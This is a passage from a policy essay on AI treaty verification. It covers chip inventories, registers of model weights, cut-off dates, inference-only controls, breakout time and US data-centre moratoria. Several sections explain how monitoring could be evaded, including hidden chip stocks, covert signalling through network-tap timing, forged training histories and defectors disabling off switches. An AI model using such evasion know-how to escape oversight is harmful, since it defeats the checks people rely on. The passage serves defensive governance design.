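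Growth this fast makes any inventory out of date before governments finish it. If sales continued at the same pace, the stock would grow by more than a third during the 120 days that Article V allows. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped a quantity of TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to a tenth of the end-2025 stock. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors in the chip factories too, so that every new chip is registered as it is made.

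All these totals are uncertain. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch's sales data span about a factor of two. The data leave out some smaller makers and do not subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the Nvidia figures come from dividing revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch's estimate was 2.54 million. That is close for an outside estimate, but the difference is 460,000 chips, each much faster than an H100.

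AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier project of the group behind Plan A, put the stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025. Epoch's later finding that the stock tripled during 2025 implies a lower starting figure of about 7 million.

China's share is harder to estimate, so American negotiators would have the least reliable figures for the country they most wanted to check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72% of the capacity delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch relies on outside analysts for its figures on Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also think that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

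Inspectors could use an outside estimate to catch a government that declared only half its chips, but an omission of 5% would be far smaller than the estimate's error. To find an omission that small, they would have to match individual serial numbers against sales records.

### What the missing chips could do

The first inventory could realistically miss 1% to 5% of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, since the estimate of smuggled chips by Scher and colleagues alone amounts to between 0.5% and 5% of that stock.

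Plan A's expected result is reportedly about as good as the lower figure. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a third-party summary, says the plan would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites, leaving 1.5% untracked. The meaning of this second-hand figure depends on whether it refers to the chips that exist on the first day or to all chips some years later, when most would have come from monitored factories.

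On the assumptions used for the 16-chip line, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

| Share missing | Missing chips (H100-equivalents) | Training possible in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 84 minutes |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 56 minutes |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 17 minutes |

If only 1% of the chips were missing, they could do about 6,200 training runs at the cap in a year, or about 60 runs of 10^26 FLOP, the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. If the stock were 50 million chips, all these numbers of chips and training runs would be two and a half times as large.

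These are upper limits, because they assume that one organisation has all the missing chips and keeps them busy. A single site with 200,000 H100s would draw 140 megawatts before cooling, and satellites would probably find it. Hidden chips are more likely to be scattered across many owners and sites, and training across distant sites has worked poorly so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful run of this kind reached about 0.1% of frontier scale.

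Scattering the chips does much more to prevent frontier training than to prevent a breach of the cap. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and many of the chips would have worn out by then. But it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days without using any other site. A treaty with a cap as low as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft therefore needs a nearly complete inventory, while one with a cap of 10^27 FLOP could tolerate many small omissions.

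### Numbers and shares

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old chips matter even if they become a small percentage of the total. Some people doubt that searching for them is worth the trouble, because a government could register all new chips as they leave the factory, and these will soon outnumber the old ones.

If 200,000 chips stay hidden while the total stock grows from 20 million to 50 million, the share of chips that are registered rises from 99% to 99.6%. Yet inspectors have found none of the hidden chips, which can still train as much as before.

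The reply is convincing for a treaty that stops progress. If nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, a hidden project has no legal competitors and could eventually overtake everyone. The share matters more under Plan A once training resumes, because monitored companies would keep building stronger models with most of the world's chips. A hidden project with 1.5% of the hardware would probably fall behind them. It could still be dangerous, for instance if it trained a model for cyberattacks, but its owner would have less to gain from cheating.

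The inspectors' job also gets a little easier over time, because hidden chips that nobody can replace will eventually wear out. Epoch puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, that would more than make up for the lost chips, unless the research restrictions worked.

### Two first inventories of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked countries' first inventories of nuclear material for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods could work for AI. The IAEA measures material in absolute amounts. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. In a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms,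 enough for about ten bombs.

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn. Inspectors had to establish whether the listed items were there and whether the list was complete. They used the operating records of the country's uranium enrichment plant to calculate how much bomb-grade material it could have produced. The first calculations didn't balance, so they worked through years of records with help from South African staff.

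In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The country had included the uranium from the bombs in its declared stock without disclosing that it had been used in weapons. The IAEA extended its investigation to the former weapons programme and reported in September that the figures agreed within the normal margin of error and that it had found no sign of missing material.

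The checking took almost two years in a cooperative country with a small nuclear programme, so 120 days for the whole world's chips looks optimistic. Chip inspectors would have one advantage, because a chip usually has a serial number and a manufacturer that recorded its sale, often in a different country from the buyer. But their equivalent of the enrichment records would be weaker, because removing chips from a data centre leaves no residue to check. Uranium that goes into a plant has to come out as product or waste, so a false record tends to produce an imbalance somewhere else.

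In its first declaration, filed in May 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratories found that the plutonium and the waste did not match. The age of the material suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a period of years. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium the country had made.

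North Korea refused access to both sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and in March the government announced that it would leave the treaty. Outside estimates of the missing plutonium ran to several kilograms or more, enough for one or two bombs, but the inspectors never got the evidence to determine the amount.

In North Korea, the inspectors detected the false declaration within months but could do little about it. The same could happen with chips if sales records and power use showed that a country had more than it declared. Under Article III of Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites at another party's request. The council's proactive decisions require consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Under this wording, either country could arguably block an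 inspection of its own sites without leaving the treaty.

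## Registering existing model weights and fixing the cut-off date

Inspectors can often trace an undeclared chip to a sale, but a model's weights are a file with no manufacturer or serial number. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and making one leaves nothing missing, unlike stealing plutonium or a chip.

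Treaty designers have mostly focused on chips rather than model weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a registry of chip locations in seven. Its tables have no row for a register of weights, partly because it covers only agreements that work through hardware.

### What a register could hold

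The closest thing to a register of weights appears in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its examples of rules that rival governments might agree on include requiring developers to report AI systems during and after training. Developers would also file a cryptographic commitment with at least one independent body for every checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Another rule would ban deploying any system that is not on an approved list, even inside the company that made it.

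A register of existing models could be simpler. For Heron, the imaginary model with a training total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it might look like this:

| Entry | What Heron's owner files | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A 64-character code computed from the weights | Compute it again from the file |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Compare with chip numbers, running times and cloud bills |
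| Date | The day training ended | Read the logs; the filing date gives the latest possible date |
| Custodian | Every company and site that holds a copy | Visit the listed sites |
| Test results | Scores on hacking, biology and AI research | Repeat the tests on a file with the same fingerprint |

The custodian entry is the weakest, because a visit to the listed sites cannot reveal an unlisted copy. The compute entry is better but needs a definition. Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute. The EU's AI Act suggests counting post-training if it happens before deployment. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. Developers have relied much more on post-training since that 2024 estimate, so a register should probably record pre-training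 and post-training compute separately.

Test results are useful only if the tested model is the one in service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a way to check this. A secure part of the processor computes the model's fingerprint during the test and again during deployment, and inspectors compare the two. The paper estimates that the method is one to four years away and leaves open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough.

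### What a fingerprint proves

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a public algorithm computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even one weight changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code, or to work back from the code to the file, so Heron's owner can publish the code without revealing the weights.

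If the owner files a hash of the model's weights on 1 July and later produces a file that matches it, that file existed on 1 July. The owner cannot train a better model in September and pass it off as the old one. This is most of what a regulator needs for an exemption based on dates, and it costs almost nothing. One filing also covers every identical copy of an open-weight model.

Users often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, so its hash no longer matches the registered one even though the model is nearly the same. A regulator could instead compare behaviour, by checking how a suspect model responds to chosen inputs. *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes a fingerprint of this kind for ownership disputes, but does not formally prove that it resists false claims. The method also needs a trusted institution to timestamp the fingerprints, and none existed when the paper was written.

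A fingerprint can't show that the owner has declared every model. Asking each company to account for its past computing wouldn't reliably reveal a missing model either, because one training run can be too small a share of the total to detect. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 23,000 H100s for 100 days at half speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The run would take less than 0.4% of a year's computing on that many chips, and the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate is far larger than that.

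It may be easier to rule out future hidden training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, proposes testing data centres for a property that inference has and frontier training lacks. An operator could then show, without revealing what it was doing, that it was not training a frontier model. The test can't show what the same chips were used for in the past.

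### Proving how a model was trained

A developer could prove the compute and data behind a model by giving an inspector a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order, and a series of checkpoints. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) rejects repeating the whole run to check the transcript because this would take as much compute as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a sample of the run.

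*SciCheck* (2026) describes the procedure clearly. The developer divides the training run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each. It then combines the hashes of these checkpoints into a single code and publishes that code. A random draw picks the segments to check only after the code is published, so the developer can't know in advance which ones to run honestly. The inspector repeats those segments from the saved starting weights and measures how close the results are to the saved end weights. They won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently.

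Sampling is likely to catch large frauds but often misses small ones. If a fraction *f* of the segments is fake and the inspector repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, assuming that a repeat always exposes a fake. Sixty checks succeed about 95% of the time if 5% of the segments are fake, but only about 6% of the time if one in a thousand is.

A forger could also invent a whole training run that ends at the right weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe the simplest case, a transcript in which training starts from the finished model. Their defence is to compute the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that changing one bit of the dataset would change both. They also found that a model briefly memorises the data it has just seen, so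 a checkpoint should do unusually well on the segment of data just before it. On a small language model with 124 million weights, their new tests used 1.3% as much compute as training. The method does not detect small additions of data, and the defence against invented runs fails for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data as it goes.

As of late 2026, the methods work at modest scale. The method in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a compact sketch of the weights at every update and replays about 1% of updates. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and training took at most 1.19 times as long in their main large-model tests. It caught nearly all data tampering on a scale that could corrupt a model. But the fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program on its own computers. That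 may be reasonable for researchers publishing papers, the users Liu and Sharma have in mind. I doubt it would hold against a government, and Cankaya's design assumes an adversary that strong.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing its contents, would need less trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proofs of single training steps can be combined into one certificate for a whole run. However, an earlier estimate put the computation needed for the proofs at about 500,000 times that of training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think a different design could reduce the developer's overhead to between 2% and 10%, with a working demonstration in about 36 months. Their paper is a blueprint with thirteen open problems, and it does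 not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each word, such as DeepSeek-V3. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof of training as needing further research, and *OVIG* (2026) calls current proof systems computationally demanding and hard to deploy for large models.

The strongest methods of verifying a model's training require the developer to publish commitments before or during training, and hardly any developers of existing models did. If a developer kept its checkpoints and data, inspectors can still repeat segments of training and run memory tests, but they cannot rule out a carefully invented history. Proofs about what a finished model can do are more promising. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a proof that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work this takes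 does not depend on how long training took. A register of old models should therefore rely more on test results than on training compute.

### Choosing the cut-off event

A cut-off rule needs a calendar date and a milestone that the model must have reached by then. The date could be when the agreement is signed or when it enters into force. The milestone could be the start or end of training, the first internal use, or public release.

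Plover is another imaginary model. Its developer plans a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^24 a day, and starts on 11 January. Governments sign the treaty on 1 April, when the run is 80% complete, and the treaty enters into force on 1 July.

| Milestone | Plover reaches it | Exempt if the date is signature (1 April)? | Exempt if the date is entry into force (1 July)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 11 January | Yes | Yes |
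| End of training | 21 April | No | Yes |
| First internal use | 5 May | No | Yes |
| Public release | 15 July | No | No |

*Start of training* protects a developer who committed money in good faith, but it is easy to abuse because anyone can start a run the day before the deadline and continue it for years. A drafter who chose this milestone would have to limit the exemption to a declared plan with a fixed amount of compute, and the developer would have to file the plan's fingerprint by the deadline.

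The *end of training* is not a fixed point, because the developer decides when it comes. On 1 April, Plover's latest checkpoint has already been trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, 80 times the cap in MIRI's draft, and the developer can declare it finished. The model would be somewhat rough, because it would miss the smaller and smaller adjustments that developers usually make towards the end of a run. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the missing fifth of the compute is equivalent to only about two and a half months of progress.

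*First internal use* matters for safety because a model can start causing damage or doing AI research at that point. But only the company's logs record it, and staff often try out checkpoints while training continues. *Public release* is by far the easiest milestone to assign a date to, although drafters would still have to decide whether a preview for selected customers counts.

Setting the cut-off at the treaty's signature is stricter than setting it at entry into force, and leaves developers less time to rush models through. Entry into force is the more usual choice, because obligations normally begin then and inspectors have no powers before then. The two dates can be years apart, as with the START treaty, which was signed in 1991 and took effect in 1994. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler report, they would grow 64-fold in three years.

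A drafter could avoid most of this by exempting only weights whose fingerprints the owner had filed by the day of signature. Filing would not require inspectors, since the owner could publish the fingerprints anywhere that reliably dates them. Plover's developer would file its 80% checkpoint on 1 April, and that version would be exempt. It could lawfully finish the run before July, but the finished model would not be exempt. This rule also avoids arguments about when training ended, because any saved file qualifies. Owners might file thousands of checkpoints, which would be a nuisance but would not exempt any model made later.

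### Runs discovered under way

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets the cut-off at the date it enters into force. It limits further training on any AI "created before" that date, but does not define "created". Plover finishes training in April, so it is clearly an existing model on 1 July. Its developer may run it on monitored chips and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, which is 2.4 hours of training at its earlier pace.

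The result is less clear if the treaty takes effect while Plover is still training, say on 1 April. Under Article IV, a government that discovers a training run above the thresholds must report it to the agreement's technical body and halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only with that body's approval, which either the United States or China can veto. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, which would weaken the developer's case. The technical body can make exceptions above the cap for things such as safety evaluations and medical technology, but a general-purpose model like Plover is unlikely to qualify.

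Article IV has no rule for the weights that a halted run leaves behind. Plover's developer could fairly argue that the 80% checkpoint was created before the treaty and is therefore an existing model. A secret run that began after the treaty would be a worse problem, because inspectors might stop it at 95% and leave the developer with a nearly finished model. The technical body can demand checkpoints from runs it has approved, and a drafter could extend this power to halted runs and ban use of the weights until the body decides what to do with them.

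### Models that laboratories have not released

By late 2026, the leading laboratories hold models stronger than any they have released. An exemption only for publicly released models would not cover these stronger models. The laboratories would have to withdraw them or apply for licences, while the public could keep using the weaker released models.

There is a good case for that result, because outsiders have had little chance to test an unreleased model. But it gives the owner a reason to hide the model, and unreleased models are the easiest to hide. MIRI's wording instead depends on when a model was created, so it allows continued use of a powerful model that only its maker has examined, unless the model is a superintelligence.

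A better rule would make registering a model and getting permission to use it separate steps. Owners would have to register every model above some size, released or not, and would face no penalty for having trained it lawfully. They could then use it only if it passed tests, as in Cankaya's example of an approved list that covers internal deployment. Some owners would still prefer to hide a model they expected to fail, but heavy penalties for concealment and rewards for whistleblowers would help deter them.

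### Why a missed model does more damage than a missed chip

A missed chip adds a small, fixed amount of computing each year until it wears out, and training a forbidden model takes many chips, along with time and electricity. A missed copy of Plover gives its holder the result of 23,000 chips working for 100 days, and the file doesn't wear out. Seizing a hidden chip reduces the hidden stock by one, but seizing a hidden copy of the weights may not deprive the holder of the model, because they may have other copies.

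Hidden weights can also run on lawful hardware. Inspectors who check only that a cluster is doing inference would not know which model it was running. Cankaya's design would address this by recording network traffic inside data centres and rerunning random samples, but it would not cover the clusters of up to 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. A small cluster can't serve millions of users, but it might be enough for a cyberattack or for work on better training methods. A hidden model could also generate training data for smaller models that stay below the cap.

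The danger comes from a few unregistered models, held by a few companies, that are well ahead of the public ones. Inspectors would do better to spend their time on those companies' staff, logs and storage than to look for every old file. A private copy of DeepSeek-V3 adds nothing to what anyone can download, and a mediocre model that a company forgot to declare is probably harmless.

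## What owners of existing chips may still do

Once a cluster is on the register, the drafters have to decide what its owner may do with it. One agreement can treat clusters differently. The table shows what each possible treatment would mean for Heron's owner, the imaginary company with 10,000 H100 chips.

| Treatment | What Heron's owner could do with the chips | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
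| Unrestricted use | Anything lawful, with nobody watching | Scher and colleagues, for up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| Monitored use in place | Run existing models and train new ones below the cap | Scher and colleagues, for large clusters |
| Inference only | Run existing models but train nothing | Plan A, during its pause |
| Relocation | Use the chips remotely after moving them to a larger site | Scher and colleagues, for smaller clusters |
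| Powering off | Keep the chips but not run them | Scher and colleagues, where inspectors cannot verify use |
| Destruction | Nothing | Plan A, for data centres built after the deal, if it collapses |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners may normally keep using their chips in place, subject to monitoring. This isn't strictly grandfathering, because the draft sets a cut-off date only for models and treats chips made after the treaty the same way as existing ones.

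Moving the chips could take longer than finding them. If the declared facilities have no room, more space must be built before the small clusters can be moved there. The draft also lets the treaty's technical body order further consolidation if a country has too many sites to monitor.

Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has security holes, so a cluster without continuous on-site monitoring would have to stay off until the technology improves. They would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites and require stricter ones where companies once trained frontier models. This would make the treaty easier to sign, although they admit that some countries may find it unfair.

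### Keeping chips to inference

Slow cables between groups of chips are the simplest way to stop a cluster from training. During training, the groups work on different data and then combine their adjustments to the weights, many thousands of times. Inference is less affected because a group that holds a full copy of the model can answer a question without the others.

One full set of adjustments to DeepSeek-V3's weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes three hours, so 10,000 rounds would take more than three years. By comparison, a thousand-word answer is only about six kilobytes.

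Inspectors would have to leave fast links inside each group, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 16 H100s. A group of that size could reach the draft's limit on further training of existing models in 73 days, but would take two years to reach the cap on new models. Slow cables between groups therefore enforce the cap on new models much better than they enforce a deployment-only permit.

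Restricting cables would also stop working as a control if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication between chips. Scher and colleagues would ban research into distributed training that could escape monitoring. Their draft also lets the technical body limit the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision.

Another approach is for operators to declare what their chips are doing and for inspectors to check the declarations. In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps record the traffic between chips, and inspectors rerun random samples of the recorded work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how this could protect trade secrets and customers' data. The operator keeps the records and gives inspectors only signed hashes of them. Inspectors later pick records at random, and the operator must enter these into a secure computer that outputs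 only what both sides have agreed to.

Checking could take fairly little work. Suppose the operator of 100,000 H100s secretly uses 1% of them for training. At 40% of peak speed, those 1,000 chips need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If a rerun always exposes a false record, 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one false record, so inspectors would need to rerun about ten samples a day. The initial equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours, and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

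All this depends on the taps recording everything. Cankaya, in *Research Note*, proposes taps simple enough for both sides to inspect physically. The operator would use its own splitters to see every bit that leaves the taps. He warns that a cheat could still hide messages in a tapped link, such as in the timing of the traffic. Such a channel would probably be too slow for sharing weight adjustments. For links between clusters, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests sampling optical cables at random, so the operator cannot predict which ones inspectors will watch.

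Controls inside the chip could be more precise. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that stop after a licensed amount of training or inference until a regulator renews the permission. If each permission covered a small enough amount, the regulator could turn off a model by not renewing.

### Which controls fit chips already sold

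Cameras, power sensors, slow cables and network taps sit outside the chip, so inspectors can add them to any cluster. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* describes its sampling of optical links as a retrofit.

On-chip controls are harder to add. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human argues that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version, while Scher and colleagues consider the security of current chips too limited. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Aguirre's first version would be backed by law and would mainly have to restrain companies, whereas Scher and colleagues want controls that a government can't break.

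Their estimate comes partly from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. It estimates that developing controls that would hold up against a capable government facing serious consequences if caught would take two to five years, while weaker versions would take only months. Getting the finished controls into use would take perhaps another four years if governments wait for new chips, according to the report, but Scher and colleagues are optimistic that retrofitting old ones would take one to two years if governments were already tracking them.

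Developing secure on-chip controls and retrofitting chips with them would therefore take three to seven years. That is about as long as a chip lasts, so many chips in use when a treaty began would wear out before they got the controls. For those chips, inspectors would have to rely on external equipment.

### How fast a defector could train a forbidden model

Monitoring can reveal that a government has started a forbidden training run, but other countries also need time to respond. The formula for breakout time shows how long they would have:

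breakout time = cap ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that the chips achieve on average. For 100,000 H100s at 990 trillion FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, the bottom of the formula is:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s

At that speed, the cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^27 FLOP in about 292 days. The registration timetable's figure of 2.8 hours for a cluster this size was calculated for faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

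A model trained in those seven hours, with 10^24 FLOP, would probably be weaker than many that the treaty had exempted. Other countries need to know how long a defector would take to train something clearly more dangerous than the existing models, and nobody knows how much computing that requires. If it takes 10^27 FLOP, they would have most of a year to respond to a defector with 100,000 chips, but only 17 days if the defector had OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

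The formula also assumes that the defector trains a model from scratch with current algorithms. A defector could instead continue training an exempt model, and better algorithms would also shorten the training. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that takes 292 days to train today would take about 32 days after two years.

### Keeping chips or destroying them

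Destroying chips lengthens breakout time because a defector has to replace them before it can train. The length of the delay depends on how fast factories can make new chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s, or 22,000 a day. At that rate, one supplier could replace a cluster of 100,000 H100s in five days. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more applies only if governments also dismantle the factories.

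Scher and colleagues would keep both the chips and the factories. They think inspectors can track the chips and verify how owners use them, so they are not convinced that a longer breakout time is worth losing every service that runs on AI chips. They also expect consolidating the chips at a few known sites to discourage governments from breaking out, because other countries could disable the chips more easily.

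The opposing argument is that a short breakout time makes any agreement fragile. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this to Plan A, in which the world's computing stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while the parties hold back software progress. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is that ten times more computing makes runaway AI improvement five times faster. From this, Forethought calculates that the runaway would be 25 times faster than without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A secret project might then build superintelligence within a week, and a government that feared this from its rival would be tempted to go first.

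This argument is stronger against adding chips than against keeping existing ones. Forethought leans towards banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through software, but it doesn't propose destroying existing chips. It reasons that governments can easily allow more chips later but would struggle to remove them once people depend on them. It concedes that progress through hardware is probably safer in one respect, since developers could use large models whose written reasoning people can read. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar plan and guesses that heavy limits on computing supply could provide 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios.

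A ban on new chips is not enough if the existing stock is already too dangerous. Together, the world's 50 million or so H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 14 hours. No single party has all of them, but the United States has most. How safe it is to leave them in place depends on whether inspectors would notice a breakout within days and whether other governments would act on the warning.

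### Plan A's removable data centres

Plan A would let the stock of chips grow but make the growth reversible. According to Astral Codex Ten, every chip, new or existing, would go into data centres that both the United States and China can audit. The United States would build its post-deal data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. According to Forethought, the chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country to keep working.

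*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, explains the odd locations. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, so it would destroy the chips as it left, and China would do the same in Canada. If the sites were far from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or one might keep its data centres. They might also decide that destroying the data centres was not worth the trouble.

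If the deal collapsed, each side would fall back on a "cold storage" stock that roughly preserved the balance from before the deal. Forethought puts the shares at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. In a 2040 collapse, China would go from having more than half as much computing as the United States to having a tenth as much.

The parties might well have to use this arrangement. The co-author cites an estimated chance of about 50% that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Forethought doubts that destruction would work, because a party that broke the agreement might need only days and could disable the off switches or send troops to defend its sites.

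Its main worry is that the other country wouldn't destroy its rival's data centres, because it would expect to lose its own in return. Under nuclear deterrence, the same fear of retaliation holds each side back, but Plan A needs the country to act despite that fear. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would create a serious new danger if the systems misread an accident as a violation.

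In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests. They would bargain over security guarantees and access to technology, and either could presumably refuse to host a target.

### Chips wear out

Unlike an exemption for weights, an exemption for chips shrinks as the chips reach the end of their lives, unless the owner may replace them. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of three to six.

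The stock of existing chips would shrink slowly at first because most of it is new. If the total grew from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents during 2026, about three-fifths of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. Those chips would last until 2029 if their lifespan is three years, or until 2032 if it is six.

Owners might also keep their chips longer than they do now. They often retire working chips because newer ones do the same job with less electricity. A treaty that made replacements scarce would give owners a reason to repair old chips. Scher and colleagues would also ban the design of more efficient chips, so existing ones would take longer to become obsolete. Chip lifetimes from a period of rapid growth are therefore a poor guide to how long an exempt cluster could run.

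Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council, led by the United States and China, limit annual chip production. The limits should let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but prevent countries from stockpiling chips before they withdraw. Scher and colleagues would ban all new production only if monitoring factories and preventing smuggling proved infeasible.

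If a limit allowed only enough production to replace existing chips, factories would have to cut output by about half to three-quarters. Maintaining a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents takes about 8 million new ones a year if chips last six years and 17 million if they last three. The stock grew by roughly 32 million in 2026.

The limit would also have to apply to computing capacity instead of the number of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so an owner who replaced every H100 with a B200 would cut the cluster's breakout time by more than half without adding a chip. If the regime allowed no replacement and a 100,000-chip cluster lost a quarter of its chips each year, its breakout time to 10^27 FLOP would rise from 292 days to almost 700 after three years.

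### American data-centre moratoria

American politicians proposed many moratoria on data centres in 2026, mostly because of electricity prices, water and local opposition. These would restrict building, while the treaty drafts mainly restrict how chips are used. None of the main moratorium proposals would shut down a finished data centre or stop its owner from training on the chips inside, but they differ on approved or half-built projects.

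The strictest proposal is the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in March. Under this bill, no one could start or continue building or upgrading "new or existing" AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. It has no exemption for approved projects, so a builder halfway through would have to stop. The owner of a finished site could keep running it but not upgrade it.

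Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the moratorium bill in June, and her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) summarizes it as a ban on new construction and on expansion of existing sites. The bill does not define upgrading. Replacing a broken H100 with another H100 looks like a repair, but installing a B200 probably counts as an upgrade, so the bill could gradually freeze a site's capacity. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

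New York's moratorium is in force and is more lenient toward pending projects. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to pause discretionary permits for building or expanding data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Applications that the agency had already declared complete are exempt (Davis Polk, 2026). The cut-off therefore depends on when the agency declared an application complete, which is much easier to date than the end of a training run. The pause has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), although Hochul expects it to last about a year.

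Fifty megawatts is a high threshold for anyone worried about breakout, because a site just below it could hold about 35,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 20 hours.

New York's legislature passed its own one-year moratorium in June, and that bill could affect finished sites too. Burns (2026) reports in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that the bill would require large data centres to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Owners of sites with water-intensive cooling might also have to make changes.

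Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She would have signed it if it had exempted a project already under way at a former mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Vermont's governor also vetoed a moratorium, but he did so because he thought existing rules were enough, according to ION Analytics (2026).

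Local bans are much more common but have had little effect so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans are holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027.

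## Licensing models after they have been trained

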